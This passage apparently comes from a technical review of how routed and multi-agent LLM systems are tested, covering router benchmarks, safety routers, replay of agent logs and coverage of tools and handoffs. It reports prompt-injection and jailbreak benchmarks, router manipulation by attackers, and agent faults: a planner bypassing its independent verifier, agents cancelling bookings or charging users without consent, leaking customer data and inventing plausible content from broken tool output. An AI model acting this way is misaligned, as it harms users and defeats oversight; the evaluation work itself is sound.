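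In most models, such a difference matters only when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. In an MoE, it can also change which expert takes the last place in the top *k*. A 1,000-token answer from Qwen3-30B-A3B involves 48,000 selections. If rounding changed one in 100,000 of them, about 38% of answers that long would contain at least one changed selection. Most changes would probably have no visible effect, but one at a fragile token could alter the next word and everything after it.

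Current serving systems still have this problem. *IsoMoE* (2026) states that batch size and the number and type of GPUs can change the output even when the model always picks the most probable token, and attributes this mainly to rounding. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports batch sensitivity in the MoE models tested. In another of Verma's experiments, changing only the software that computes attention altered the text for 39–55% of prompts. Verma also cites a comparison of five serving programs in which one model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by 16.6 percentage points and the success rate of jailbreaks on identical weights varied by 8.9 points. Some of that variation came from different default settings, which a tester can correct.

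Software that always adds numbers in the same order can prevent differences between batches, but it is slower. According to *IsoMoE*, turning on the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program, reduced the throughput of Llama-3 models by up to 52%. A company may accept this slowdown during testing but not in its product. Its testers can then reproduce any failure exactly, but they see only one of the routes that the same prompt might take in use.

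A tester can look for the others by sending important prompts repeatedly, alongside different traffic each time. Different answers don't prove that different experts ran, because rounding can also change the answers of models without experts. To find out whether they did, the tester needs a log of every selected expert and its weight.

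## Benchmark studies of routers that choose a model

A layer of experts offers trillions of possible selections, but a model router chooses among a few models, or at most a few dozen. Researchers can therefore run every model on every prompt and check how good the router's choices were.

### How a router benchmark works

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) describes the usual way to benchmark a router. The benchmark's developers collect and grade each model's answer to each prompt once, which gives a table of grades with a row for each prompt and a column for each model. To score a router, they look up the grade for the model it picks on each prompt, without running the models again.

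| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C | Router's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a lease | Right | Wrong | Right | A |
| Compare two phone plans | Right | Wrong | Wrong | C |
| Fix a sorting function | Wrong | Right | Wrong | B |
| Speed up a database query | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | A |

This router gets two of the four prompts right, or 50%. Benchmarks compare that score with two others. The best-single-model baseline sends every prompt to the model with the highest overall score, here A, which scores 50%. The oracle is a hypothetical router that gives a correct answer whenever any model has one, and it scores 75%. A router could therefore gain at most 25 percentage points over the baseline, and this one gains nothing. Unlike A, it gets the third prompt right, by using B, and the second wrong, by using C. This difference matters if one of those failures is more serious than the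 other.

The oracle also benefits from luck, because the table holds only one answer per cell. If three models each had an independent 50% chance of answering a prompt correctly, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time, but no router's expected accuracy could exceed 50%. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) cites an estimate that this kind of noise makes up 12–36% of the reported gap between routers and the oracle.

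### Questions that every model gets wrong

No model in the table can speed up the database query, so the router's choice makes no difference there. Let *β* be the share of prompts on which every model fails, and *a* the accuracy of the best single model. A router can score at most 1 − *β*, so its largest possible gain is

$$(1 - \beta) - a$$

In the example, *β* is 25% and *a* is 50%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured these quantities for up to 67 models from 21 providers.

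| | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate science, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Questions | 330 | 63 | 130 |
| Best single model | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| Every model wrong | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Oracle | 94.8% | 92.1% | 100% |

There are only 17 shared failures in mathematics and five in programming, so the estimates are rough. For programming, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6% to 17.6%. A router could beat the best model on only 37 of the 330 mathematics questions, those that the best model got wrong and at least one other model got right.

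The zero for science comes from the multiple-choice format. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the questions and had five AI judges grade the written answers, all the models failed the same ten (12.7%). With four options and 52 models, even guessing would almost always produce at least one correct answer to a question. A multiple-choice benchmark can therefore make it look as if a perfect router would never fail.

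Developers often judge whether models complement each other from how strongly the errors of each pair correlate. Chen shows that these correlations don't determine *β*, the share of questions that every model fails. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one pool, all three fail the first question, and each fails one of the other questions alone. In another pool, no model fails the first question, and a different pair fails each of the others. Each model fails two questions in both pools, and each pair shares one failure, but *β* is 25% in the first pool and zero in the second. On the mathematics questions, a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted a *β* of 2.3%, less than half of the actual 5.2%.

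If a main model and its fallback each fail on 10% of requests, both could fail on 1% or 10% of requests, depending on how much their failures overlap.

Chen's four routers captured almost none of the possible gain. On an easier mix of questions with 15 models, the best single model scored 92.3% and the oracle 96.7%. On held-out questions, one trained router scored 90.6% and the best single model 90.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two stronger designs did worse than the best single model. The fourth router, GPT-5-mini, read each question with a summary of every model's strengths and picked the overall best model every time. Chen did not train routers on the three benchmarks in the table, so it is unknown how much of the larger possible gains on those benchmarks a real router could achieve.

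### Choosing the baseline

Chen chose the best single model using the same questions used to score it. A developer can't do that, because they have to choose a model before users send their requests. The alternative is to use training data both to choose the single model and to train the router, then score both on new prompts.

The choice of baseline can change whether the router appears to beat the best single model. Suppose the first two prompts in the example are training data and the two programming prompts are the test. Model A does best in training but fails both test prompts. Model B does best on the test, with one of two correct. The router also gets one of two, so it ties with B, the baseline chosen in hindsight, but beats A, the baseline chosen from training data, by 50 percentage points.

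LLMRouterBench, a major router benchmark, chooses its baseline with hindsight. Bhatti and Vaddina measured what this does to evaluations of safety routers, which try to send each request to the model least likely to give a harmful answer. They worked mainly with four existing collections of results:

- HELM Safety has answers from 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. An answer counts as harmful if either of two AI judges says so.
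- HarmBench covers 19 models and 16 methods of attack.
- AgentDojo tests agents that encounter malicious instructions in the results of their tool calls. For 478 scenarios it has a run from each of 28 model configurations.
- A skill-injection collection has 1,342 runs in which undefended agents load files with hidden instructions.

They also used XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests.

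The main experiment used HELM Safety. Bhatti and Vaddina formed pools of two, three, five or all 44 models and divided the requests into five parts. In each of five rounds, they used four parts to choose the baseline and train the router, then tested both on the fifth. They divided the requests in two ways, at random and by category. In the division by category, the test requests came from categories absent from training.

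Choosing the baseline on training data instead of test data raised its harm rate by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points under random splits and by 4.5 to 11.3 points with held-out categories. The table gives harm rates from a second run with held-out categories.

| Models in the pool | Baseline chosen with hindsight | Router | Baseline chosen on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
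| 3 | 12.8% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

At every pool size, the router does worse than the hindsight baseline and, on average, better than the other baseline. With 44 models, even a perfect router could only tie with the hindsight baseline, because in every round at least one model happened to give no harmful answers on the test requests.

The difference between the baselines has two sources. Let *h<sub>j</sub>* be the true harm rate of model *j* on requests like those in the test, *ĥ<sub>j</sub>* its measured rate on the test, and *t* the model that looked safest in training. The expected cost *C* of choosing without the test answers is

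$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \left(\mathbb{E}[h_t] - \min_j h_j\right) + \left(\min_j h_j - \mathbb{E}\left[\min_j \hat{h}_j\right]\right)$$

The first bracket is the harm from picking the wrong model, which can grow when the test categories differ from those in training. The second is luck. If two models both had a true harm rate of 20% and each faced 80 test requests, the lower of their measured rates would average about 17.5%. A hindsight baseline always takes the lower rate, but no router could achieve that 2.5-point reduction in actual use.

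### Routers that always pick the same model

The router's average advantage over the training-data baseline is less impressive than the table suggests, because the median difference was zero. Usually the router simply used the baseline's model. Bhatti and Vaddina's router predicts the chance *p<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) that model *i* gives a harmful answer to request *x*, and blends this with the model's average predicted chance:

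$$s_i(x) = \lambda\, p_i(x) + (1 - \lambda)\, \bar{p}_i$$

The router picks the model with the lowest score. Suppose model A has a predicted risk of 10% on one request and 20% on average, while model B has 15% on that request and 12% on average. With *λ* = 1, the router uses only the risk for that request and picks A. With *λ* = 0.5, A scores 15% and B scores 13.5%, so the router picks B. With *λ* = 0, it uses only the averages, so it picks B for every request.

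Bhatti and Vaddina tuned *λ* on the training categories and nearly always got zero. In 82% to 91% of the combinations of pool and test round, the router used the training-data baseline's model for every test request. With all 44 models, it did so in three of five rounds. When it differed from the baseline, it usually picked another single model for every request. A fixed choice of model accounted for 98% of the router's average gain in pools of two and all of it in larger pools.

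The router used more than one model much more often under random splits, where the test categories also appeared in the training data. It did so in 59% to 100% of cases, and on average it beat even the hindsight baseline, by 1.5 to 3.6 points. A random split is the right test if future requests will resemble past ones. But safety routers also face new kinds of attack, which held-out categories imitate better.

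### How far the baseline result extends

The direction of the bias is certain, because a model chosen with hindsight can't do worse on the test than one chosen without it. Its size varies a great deal. On AgentDojo, with pools of two to five models, the bias was 0.3–0.4 points under random splits and 2.7–2.8 points when whole groups of tasks were held out. On LLMRouterBench's own data, choosing with hindsight made no difference with the full pool of 20 models.

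Bhatti and Vaddina extended the comparison to seven safety collections, which they selected using rules fixed in advance. Three met their registered criterion for a larger penalty under held-out groups, and a fourth passed only a test they added later. The penalty was large only in the main HELM set. For AIR-Bench, one of the seven, they had predicted a penalty of at least 2 points and found 0.5. The collections share some prompts and models, so they are not seven independent tests.

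Even the HELM result depends on how it is measured. With all 44 models, the loss drops from 11.3 points to 1.2 if only one of the two judges decides what is harmful. In two-model pools, removing copyright requests reduces the extra loss from held-out categories, compared with random splits, from 4.1 points to 1.1.

The paper lists further limits. Its data are in English, and the chat requests are mostly single-turn. Automated judges made nearly all the harm decisions. The 478 AgentDojo scenarios cover only one family of attacks, and the best configuration was so safe that a perfect router could reduce harm by at most two points. The paper describes the lack of an agent benchmark whose models have different weaknesses as the main gap in its evidence. Harm rates also don't measure usefulness. Of the 44 models, the one with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as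 the median model.

In AgentDojo, the router picks a model before the agent has read any tool results, so the malicious instructions in those results can't affect its choice. A router that could change models during the task might respond to them, but the lookup method doesn't work for such a router.

### Switching models partway through a task

A lookup table works for single questions because the router's choice doesn't change the question. In a multi-step task, each action affects what the agent sees next. Suppose model A opens a configuration file at step 10 of a logged run, but the router would have switched to model B at that point. If B runs the tests instead, the rest of A's log describes a situation that B never encounters.

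Gonuguntla measured how often this happens in software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The two models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, called the small and the large model here. For each of 30 tasks per setting:

1. One model worked on the task until it finished or reached 50 steps.
2. Gonuguntla rebuilt the state of the task at 30% and at 70% of the run by repeating the recorded commands in a fresh environment. Of 11,702 repeated commands, all but one returned the same status code as before.
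3. From each point, the other model continued in one copy and the original model continued in another.

The second copy is a control, because the same model may also act differently when rerun. The table shows how much of the original log after the switch point still applied, up to the first action that differed.

| Direction and time of the switch | Other model continues | Same model continues |
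|---|---|---|
| Small to large, early | 3% | 27% |
| Small to large, late | 34% | 63% |
| Large to small, early | 8% | 74% |
| Large to small, late | 39% | 86% |

After an early switch, about three in four runs differed from the log at the first action. The controls did so in 35% of cases for the small model and 6% for the large one. The small model's controls varied this much even though it always picked the most probable token, probably because of the rounding effects described in the previous section. So even a log of the same model can be a poor guide to its next run.

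In five runs, the switch changed whether the agent solved the task. None of the 359 controls showed such a change. If switching had no effect, all five changes would fall among the switched runs about 3% of the time. This overstates the evidence, because the five changes came from only three tasks. Both models solved between 0% and 3% of tasks, which left little room for changes.

Gonuguntla also tested a simple replay method, which predicts the result of a switch from the new model's own complete run on the same task. Its predictions were right 97–100% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either the predicted or the actual result was a success. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. Gonuguntla acknowledges that there may be no published benchmark that uses this exact method, and the study does not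 show that replay ranks routers in the wrong order. It used one kind of agent and two small, compressed models.

Importance sampling, which corrects for a changed distribution, helps little over so many steps. If the new model were 80% as likely as the old one to take each logged action, a 50-step log would have a weight of 0.8<sup>50</sup>, about 0.00001. A reliable test has to run the new model from the point of the switch, which takes far more computation than a lookup.

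### How wording affects the choice

Users phrase the same request in different ways, and a router may send those versions to different models. Many routers estimate the probability that a strong model would give a better answer than a weak one, and use the strong model if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, set the thresholds of four such routers so that half the prompts in each test set went to the strong model. For one router, the required threshold was between 0.221 and 0.229 on all four sets, which ranged from school mathematics to jailbreaks. This suggests that its scores vary little, in which case a rewording that shifts the score by 0.01 could change which model the router picks. Attackers can also exploit this sensitivity by adding text that pushes a request towards the model they want.

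Some evidence suggests that routers depend on vocabulary. Bhatti and Vaddina compared ways of representing a request for their harm predictor, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for ranking every harmful case above every harmless one. Counting words and word pairs scored 0.65 on held-out categories, while a small language model meant to capture the meaning of a sentence scored 0.61. Request length scored only 0.53 on average, but it did better than the word counts for 12 of the 44 models. A predictor based on word counts or length can give different scores to two requests that mean the same thing.

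None of this shows how often ordinary rewording changes the chosen model. Bhatti and Vaddina scored their routers on fixed requests, as did Chen. A tester could measure this with little compute by rewording each prompt several times and running only the router. The measurement would need careful interpretation, though. In the example table, a rewording that moves the lease request from A to C changes the model but not the result, whereas one that moves the phone-plan request from C to A turns a wrong answer into a right one. A router that always picks the same model would also score as perfectly stable, even though it is useless as a router.

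### Reporting risk by severity

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which requests a router gets wrong. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose evaluating the complete system, including its router, search tools, memory and human reviewers. They point out that a router can predict average model quality well and still wrongly send high-severity requests to the cheap model. They would therefore test on requests from actual use and report separate results for high-severity, adversarial and unfamiliar requests.

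They also want developers to report risk against the share of requests that the system answers automatically. They call this share coverage, which is a different quantity from test coverage. If *u*(*x*) is an uncertainty score and the system answers only when it is at most *τ*, the coverage *κ* and the risk *R* are

$$\kappa(\tau) = \Pr(u(x) \le \tau), \qquad R(\tau) = \mathbb{E}[\text{loss} \mid u(x) \le \tau]$$

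Suppose an assistant answers all of 1,000 requests and makes 40 mistakes, a risk of 4%. If it answers only the 800 with the lowest uncertainty and passes the rest to a person, it might make eight mistakes, a risk of 1%. Now suppose 40 of those 800 requests involve payments and account for six of the eight mistakes. The risk for payments is then 15%, even though the overall risk is 1%.

RADE (risk-adjusted deployment efficiency) subtracts the costs of computation, retries, human review and minor failures from the value of the completed work. Each severe harm instead has a maximum allowed probability, and saving money can't justify exceeding it. Abbas and colleagues say these limits should hold for every affected group. By the earlier calculation, verifying a limit of 0.1% for payment requests would take 2,995 clean tests on payments alone.

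To test updates, they propose measuring the share of requests whose type of outcome changes, such as from an answer to a referral. This would catch a retrained router that refers fewer cases to a person. It would miss a switch to a worse model if both models answer, unless the tester also compares the answers or records the route.

Abbas and colleagues describe RADE as conceptual and report no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that it finds faults ordinary evaluations miss. Its minimum reporting set has eight parts, including failures by severity and the destinations of referred cases, but it does not require results for each route. A developer could therefore report all eight parts without revealing that a rarely used fallback model had never been tested.

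## Covering the tools and handoffs in agent workflows

Most agent workflows have too many routes to list, but the developer writes down which tools each agent may call and which other agents it may hand a conversation to. Kahani and Bagherzadeh turn these declarations into test obligations.

### From source code to obligations

The method represents a workflow as a graph of agents and tools with three kinds of link. Permitted links connect an agent to tools it may call, restricted links to tools it must not call, and handoff links to agents that can take over from it.

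The main example is a small airline customer-service program that comes with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A triage agent receives every message and has no tools of its own. It passes general questions to an FAQ agent and seat changes to a seat-booking agent. The FAQ agent can call a lookup tool, and the seat-booking agent can call a tool that updates seats. Both can hand the conversation back to triage. Three agents and two tools make six agent-tool pairs, of which two are permitted and four are restricted.

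| Criterion | What the tests must show | Obligations in the airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent coverage | Every agent that a conversation can reach takes part | 3 |
| Permitted-tool coverage | Every agent uses each tool it may call | 2 |
| Restricted-tool coverage | There is explicit evidence of what happens at each forbidden pair | 4 |
| Handoff coverage | Control passes along every declared handoff | 4 |

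That makes 13 obligations. For a test suite *X* and a list of obligations *O*, coverage is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, O) = \frac{|\{\omega \in O : W(x, \omega) \text{ for some } x \in X\}|}{|O|}$$

where *W*(*x*, *ω*) is true if test *x* produced the evidence that obligation *ω* requires. The tester calculates this separately for each criterion. A suite that reaches all three agents, uses both tools, makes two of the four handoffs and never probes a restriction scores 100%, 100%, 50% and 0%. If a criterion has no obligations, its coverage counts as 100%.

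The procedure has five steps:

1. A program loads the workflow's source code and reads the agents, tools and handoffs from it.
2. It builds the graph, drops any agent that no chain of handoffs can reach, and writes an objective for each obligation, such as "the seat-booking agent uses the seat-update tool".
3. A language model writes a user message meant to achieve the objective without naming the agent or the tool.
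4. The workflow processes the message, with stand-ins for the real tools, while a log records which agents, tools and handoffs it used.
5. If the log lacks the required evidence, the language model reads what happened and tries another message, up to five in all.

In one workflow, the test aimed to trigger a handoff from a general assistant to a Spanish-speaking agent. The first three messages asked for help in Spanish and failed because the assistant answered them itself. The fourth asked for either a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could assist in Spanish, and it triggered the handoff. Few real users would offer that choice, so the test shows that the handoff works but not that an ordinary Spanish speaker would ever trigger it.

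### Why a missing call is not a test

Kahani and Bagherzadeh don't count the absence of a forbidden call as coverage, because the logs don't show why the call is missing. If the FAQ agent never called the seat-update tool, it may have refused a request to change a seat, or the tests may have asked it only about baggage. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore require an explicit event, such as a rejected call, a recorded refusal or an attempt to make the call. To provoke such an event, the language model writes a message meant to make the agent call the forbidden tool.

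Their experiments report a narrower measure, the number of restricted links on which a message provoked an attempted call. A zero therefore means that up to five messages failed to provoke an attempt. It does not show that the restriction holds when an agent encounters it. In the airline workflow, the count was zero out of four, largely because the triage agent sent seat-change requests to the seat-booking agent, as the designer intended. This result is evidence about the triage agent's routing, since the FAQ agent never had the chance to misuse the tool.

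The zero also leaves out a forbidden call. During a test aimed at the seat-booking agent, the triage agent tried to use the FAQ lookup tool. That agent and tool are one of the four restricted pairs, but the attempt did not count because the test had a different target. Searching the logs of all the tests for all forbidden pairs would show which restrictions failed.

### Results on ten workflows

Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied the method to ten workflows built with the same toolkit, with 403 obligations in total. Of these, 49 concern reaching an agent. The results for the others were:

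| Type of link | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tool | 65 | 45 exercised (69%) |
| Handoff | 41 | 31 exercised (76%) |
| Restricted tool | 248 | 23 violations (9%) |

The paper's abstract gives different numbers, 54 of 75 permitted links and 36 of 48 handoffs, but only the numbers in this table match the results for each workflow and the total of 403.

Distance from the entry agent explains many of the misses. In four workflows, every permitted tool was at most one handoff away, and the tests exercised all seven links. In three others, a coordinator chose among specialists, and the tests exercised 19 of 23 links. The coordinator sometimes picked a different specialist with a similar role. The last three workflows had longer chains or technical complications, and the tests exercised 19 of 35 links.

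Eleven of the 20 missed tool links came from a single investment workflow. Many of these were handoffs that the extraction program had wrongly listed as tools, so the test software could not call them. Without that workflow, the tests exercised 32 of 41 permitted tool links, or 78%. A missed link may therefore indicate a gap in the tests, a route that users can hardly reach, or a mistake in the graph, and someone has to investigate which.

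The violations occurred in six of the ten workflows. In a financial research workflow, for example, a planner is supposed to pass its work to a separate verifier. When prompted for one complete answer with verification included, the planner tried to call the verifier's tools itself. The workflow could then skip the independent check and still present the answer as verified.

However, some of the violations counted in the 9% rate may break no rule that anyone had in mind, because the restricted links in all ten workflows are all the pairs that the developer did not permit. The stand-ins also record attempts to use tools that an agent may not have in the real workflow, where the same attempt would presumably fail. Such an attempt still shows that the agent would misuse the tool if a later version gave it access.

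Most of the workflows are demonstrations or research projects, and each evaluation ran only once. The same small model, GPT-4.1-mini, generated the messages and served as the agents. The tests took about 11 hours, with nearly half of that time spent on the largest workflow.

Two further experiments on the airline workflow provide little evidence. In the first, the tests exercised both permitted tools under both loose and strict routing instructions, so there was no room for improvement. In the second, the tools returned either an error message or malformed data. The agents passed in all four cases because they never crashed or showed the user the raw error. But an agent sometimes turned malformed data into plausible-looking content, and the check accepted it because it did not test whether the answer was true.

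### Graphs inferred from conversations

An outside tester usually can't read an agent's source code. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentEval, a system that builds a graph of the agent's workflow from chat alone. It looks for workflow boundaries, the points where an agent must check something before it continues, such as whether the user has confirmed a cancellation.

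AgentEval first holds 12 conversations with the agent, each up to six turns long. It asks what the agent can do, completes two ordinary tasks and repeats an earlier request to see whether the outcome is the same. In the remaining conversations, it explores whatever the earlier ones covered least. A language model then labels each reply with an activity, such as "request confirmation", and a program builds a graph with an arrow from each activity to the one that followed it. The graph had 46 activities and 54 arrows for the airline agent in τ³-bench, a benchmark unrelated to the airline program above.

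AgentEval then writes up to 50 boundary tests. Each one replays the conversation that leads to an activity and changes one thing at that point, such as saying "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation. A separate model judges the result from the conversation text. AgentEval also writes up to 50 functional tests, which repeat tasks that the agent completed successfully during exploration.

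Unlike the graph that Kahani and Bagherzadeh extract, this one has activities as nodes rather than components, so it doesn't show which agent or tool produced a reply. It also includes only what happened in the conversations, while source code can contain links that no one has used. If each of the 12 exploratory conversations had an independent 5% chance of entering some branch, there would be a 54% chance that they all missed it, in which case the tests would never target it.

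The graph can also contain routes that no conversation took. One conversation might go from a booking lookup to a confirmation to a cancellation, and another from a price quote to a confirmation to a flight change. The graph would then also contain a route from the booking lookup to the confirmation to the flight change.

Lin and colleagues tested four customer-service agents from τ³-bench and found real faults in all of them:

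- A user asked to cancel an $8,872 airline booking and withdrew the request in the next message. The agent cancelled the booking anyway, without asking for confirmation.
- A retail agent refused to discuss another customer's order but revealed that customer's user ID, city, state and ZIP code.
- A banking agent closed a credit-card account while a replacement card was in the post, although its own search had just returned the rule against doing so.
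- A telecom agent added $4.00 of data to a bill when the user had asked for the price and had not yet agreed to it.

All four faults concern what an agent did at a particular moment. Each agent was allowed to use the tools involved, so a report on permitted links would have counted these calls as successful coverage.

Lin's team used a second language model, with access to the source code and tool calls, to check the judge's verdicts. By the second model's labels, the judge wrongly failed 1–6% of correct runs in functional tests and 3–7% in boundary tests. But when the researchers checked the supposed faults by hand, they confirmed only 43 of 69 from functional tests and 43 of 81 from boundary tests.

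If the other 38 boundary results were false alarms, the average false-alarm rate for boundary tests would roughly double, from about 4% to 9%. The published averages imply about 115 alarms on valid boundary tests, so a developer who investigated every alarm would find a real fault in a little over a third of them. That may be acceptable for an agent that can cancel an $8,872 booking, but the low false-alarm rates alone understate the work of investigating alarms.

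The graph helped more for some agents than for others. AgentEval's tests covered 39 to 46 different boundaries on average, depending on the agent. When the test-writing model was given the same conversations without the graph, its tests covered 9.6 fewer boundaries for the airline agent but only 0.6 fewer for the telecom agent, a difference well within the variation between repetitions.

The team also planted faults, and the tests caught 28 of 32 altered instructions on average, but only 17 of 29 faulty tools. Agents sometimes worked out the right value from context despite a tool's mistake, which hid the fault from a judge reading only the chat. If a tool silently changed a refund amount while the agent reported the original figure, no test based on the conversation could detect the change. A wrong price that an agent quotes during exploration can also become the expected answer in a later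 test.

### What link coverage leaves out

A tester with the source code has a fuller list, but can complete most of it quickly. In the airline example, a user could ask about baggage and then change seats in the same conversation. Triage hands over to the FAQ agent, which looks up the answer and hands back. Triage then hands over to the seat-booking agent, which updates the seat and hands back. This conversation reaches three agents, uses two permitted tools and includes four handoffs, so it meets nine of the 13 obligations and leaves only the restrictions to test.

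It leaves a good deal untested:

- **Order:** The user might change seats first and ask about baggage afterwards. If the seat-booking agent hands back with a note saying "request complete", triage might end the conversation before the second question.
- **Repetition:** If the seat-update tool is slow to reply, the agent might call it again and charge the seat fee twice.
- **Arguments:** The agent might send the right tool another passenger's booking number.
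- **Accumulated context:** After forty messages, the passenger's request for a wheelchair-accessible seat may no longer be in the part of the conversation that the next agent receives.

The number of possible tool sequences grows quickly with the number of steps. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of six steps has 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 possible sequences. Five tests can cover every tool at every step if each uses a different tool throughout. With a covering array, 25 tests can cover every pair of choices at any two steps. Neither suite is guaranteed to find a fault that occurs only after three particular choices in a row.

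*AgentAssay* similarly objects that tool coverage counts one trivial call as much as calls with many different inputs. It adds a measure of how many extreme argument values the tests have tried, such as an empty list or the longest permitted text. In the assistant example at the start, a query of more than 200 characters would be one of these values if the tool's description included the limit.

To measure coverage of whole sequences, *AgentAssay* borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the tests have produced *d* different sequences, of which *f*<sub>1</sub> appeared exactly once and *f*<sub>2</sub> exactly twice, the estimated total is

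$$d + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

Suppose a suite has produced 12 different sequences, six of them only once and three exactly twice. The estimated total is 12 + 36/6 = 18, which puts coverage at 67%. If the next test produces a new sequence, the estimate rises to about 21 and coverage falls to 61%, even though the suite has improved. A team that blocks releases whenever coverage falls would penalise testers for finding new sequences. The formula also fails if no sequence has appeared exactly twice, which is likely when an agent rarely repeats a sequence.

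*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* found that developers' tests exercised every outcome for 38% of the conditions that handle tool calls, but for only 14% of those that control handoffs between agents. The paper suggests that tool calls are easier to test because they follow a fixed format, so a developer can write a valid one by hand. A handoff may depend on earlier messages, tool results and the state of several components, and a test has to reproduce all of these consistently.

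Good test software makes this easier. Kimi Code, one of the ten systems in that study, has reusable helpers that play back realistic sequences of model replies and tool results. Its tests covered 83% of the branches in the code that depends on a model's output, compared with an average of 41% across all ten systems. But the helpers replace the model with a script, so the tests check how the surrounding program handles a sequence but don't measure how often a real model would produce it.

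The same limits apply to lists of unsafe behaviour. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) generated 1,000 tests for each of two agent environments. It compared the unsafe patterns revealed by the first 10 tests, the first 20 and so on up to 100 with rules drawn from existing benchmarks. More tests gave broader coverage, but the paper describes complete coverage as unattainable in practice.

### Repeating the same request

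An agent can handle the same request differently each time, so even a complete list of requests would not determine the routes. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models. Depending on the model, ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences. In an earlier study that Yagubyan cites, agents that could only search produced 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences in ten runs.

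Yagubyan measures how much two runs differ by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one tool sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. Subtracting the result from 1 gives their similarity. For example, "search, look up, book" and "search, book" differ by one deletion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The average similarity over all pairs of runs was 0.87. When two runs differed, the first difference came within the first two steps 60% of the time.

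A high average similarity between runs can hide a rare route. If nine runs use the same sequence and the tenth has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them, the average over all 45 pairs is still 0.9. For test coverage, a list of the different sequences is therefore more useful than the average. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counts unique sequences and records the first step at which runs diverge.

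Agents failed more often when their choice of tools varied. They completed 90% of tasks correctly in the half of the results with more consistent tool sequences, compared with 61% in the other half. Harder tasks may cause both inconsistency and failure, so this doesn't prove that variation itself causes failure. The arguments passed to the tools varied more than the choice of tools, but that variation did not predict failure, and Yagubyan calls it benign. This may not hold for tools that are more sensitive to their arguments. If a document search cuts off long queries, for example, a longer wording can lose the user's restriction. The results also come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

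Developers already repeat tests for this reason. *Behavioral Testing for AI Agents*, a 2026 guide from the software company Red Hat, recommends sending each request to the live agent eight times and requiring, for example, the right tool in at least 85% of runs, which means at least seven of the eight. An agent that picks the right tool 70% of the time would still pass about one time in four, while one that picks it 90% of the time would fail about one time in five. Eight runs can catch an agent that has stopped working properly, but they can't reliably distinguish a fairly good agent from a mediocre one.

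Eight runs are also too few to reliably find a rare route. If an agent takes a route on 5% of attempts at a request, eight runs will miss it 66% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Each run must start from the same state. If the first run of the airline test changes the seat in a shared database, the second starts with a different booking and doesn't repeat the test.

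*AgentAssay* estimates that a more sensitive test, with a 90% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point fall in the success rate, needs about 100 runs per scenario. A suite of 50 scenarios would then need 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 per run for a complex task, each check of the suite would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In the paper's experiments, stopping each test as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%. But these calculations treat all runs of a scenario as one group. If 5% of runs take a different route, 100 runs test that route only about five times, and stopping early could reduce that to one.

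## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Every coverage score is based on the assumption that a suite with higher coverage detects more faults. To check this, researchers need programs with known faults, and in ordinary software they usually create such programs through mutation testing.

### Mutation testing

A mutation tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition or a missing function call. A test suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. In the example assistant, one mutant might send easy requests to the reasoning model and hard ones to the fast model. A suite that checks only whether answers are correct might not kill this mutant, because both models may answer the test questions correctly.

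Some mutants can't be killed. If a loop adds 1 to a counter and stops when the counter equals 10, changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" doesn't change the result. Testers call such mutants equivalent and leave them out of the mutation score, which is the share of the remaining mutants that a suite kills.

### Suites of the same size

A large suite tends to have high coverage and to kill many mutants because it has more tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, separated the effect of coverage from that of suite size in five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests, 1,000 for each program at each of several fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests.

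They compared coverage with mutation scores using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 if the suite with higher coverage always kills more mutants and 0 if coverage doesn't predict which suite kills more. When they mixed suites of all sizes, *τ* was between 0.79 and 0.95. When they compared only suites of the same size, it fell from about 0.85 to essentially zero for one program, Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for another, Apache POI. At 0.46, the suite with higher coverage kills more mutants in 73% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

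Stricter criteria such as branch coverage did no better than statement coverage, because suites with high statement coverage nearly always had high branch coverage too. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but is a poor target.

Their design couldn't measure that useful part. They treated every mutant that survived the developers' full suite as equivalent to the original program, which was up to 35% of the mutants in one program. This excluded any fault in code that the developers' tests never reached. In a routed system, a coverage report should help to find faults on untested routes, which this design would leave out.

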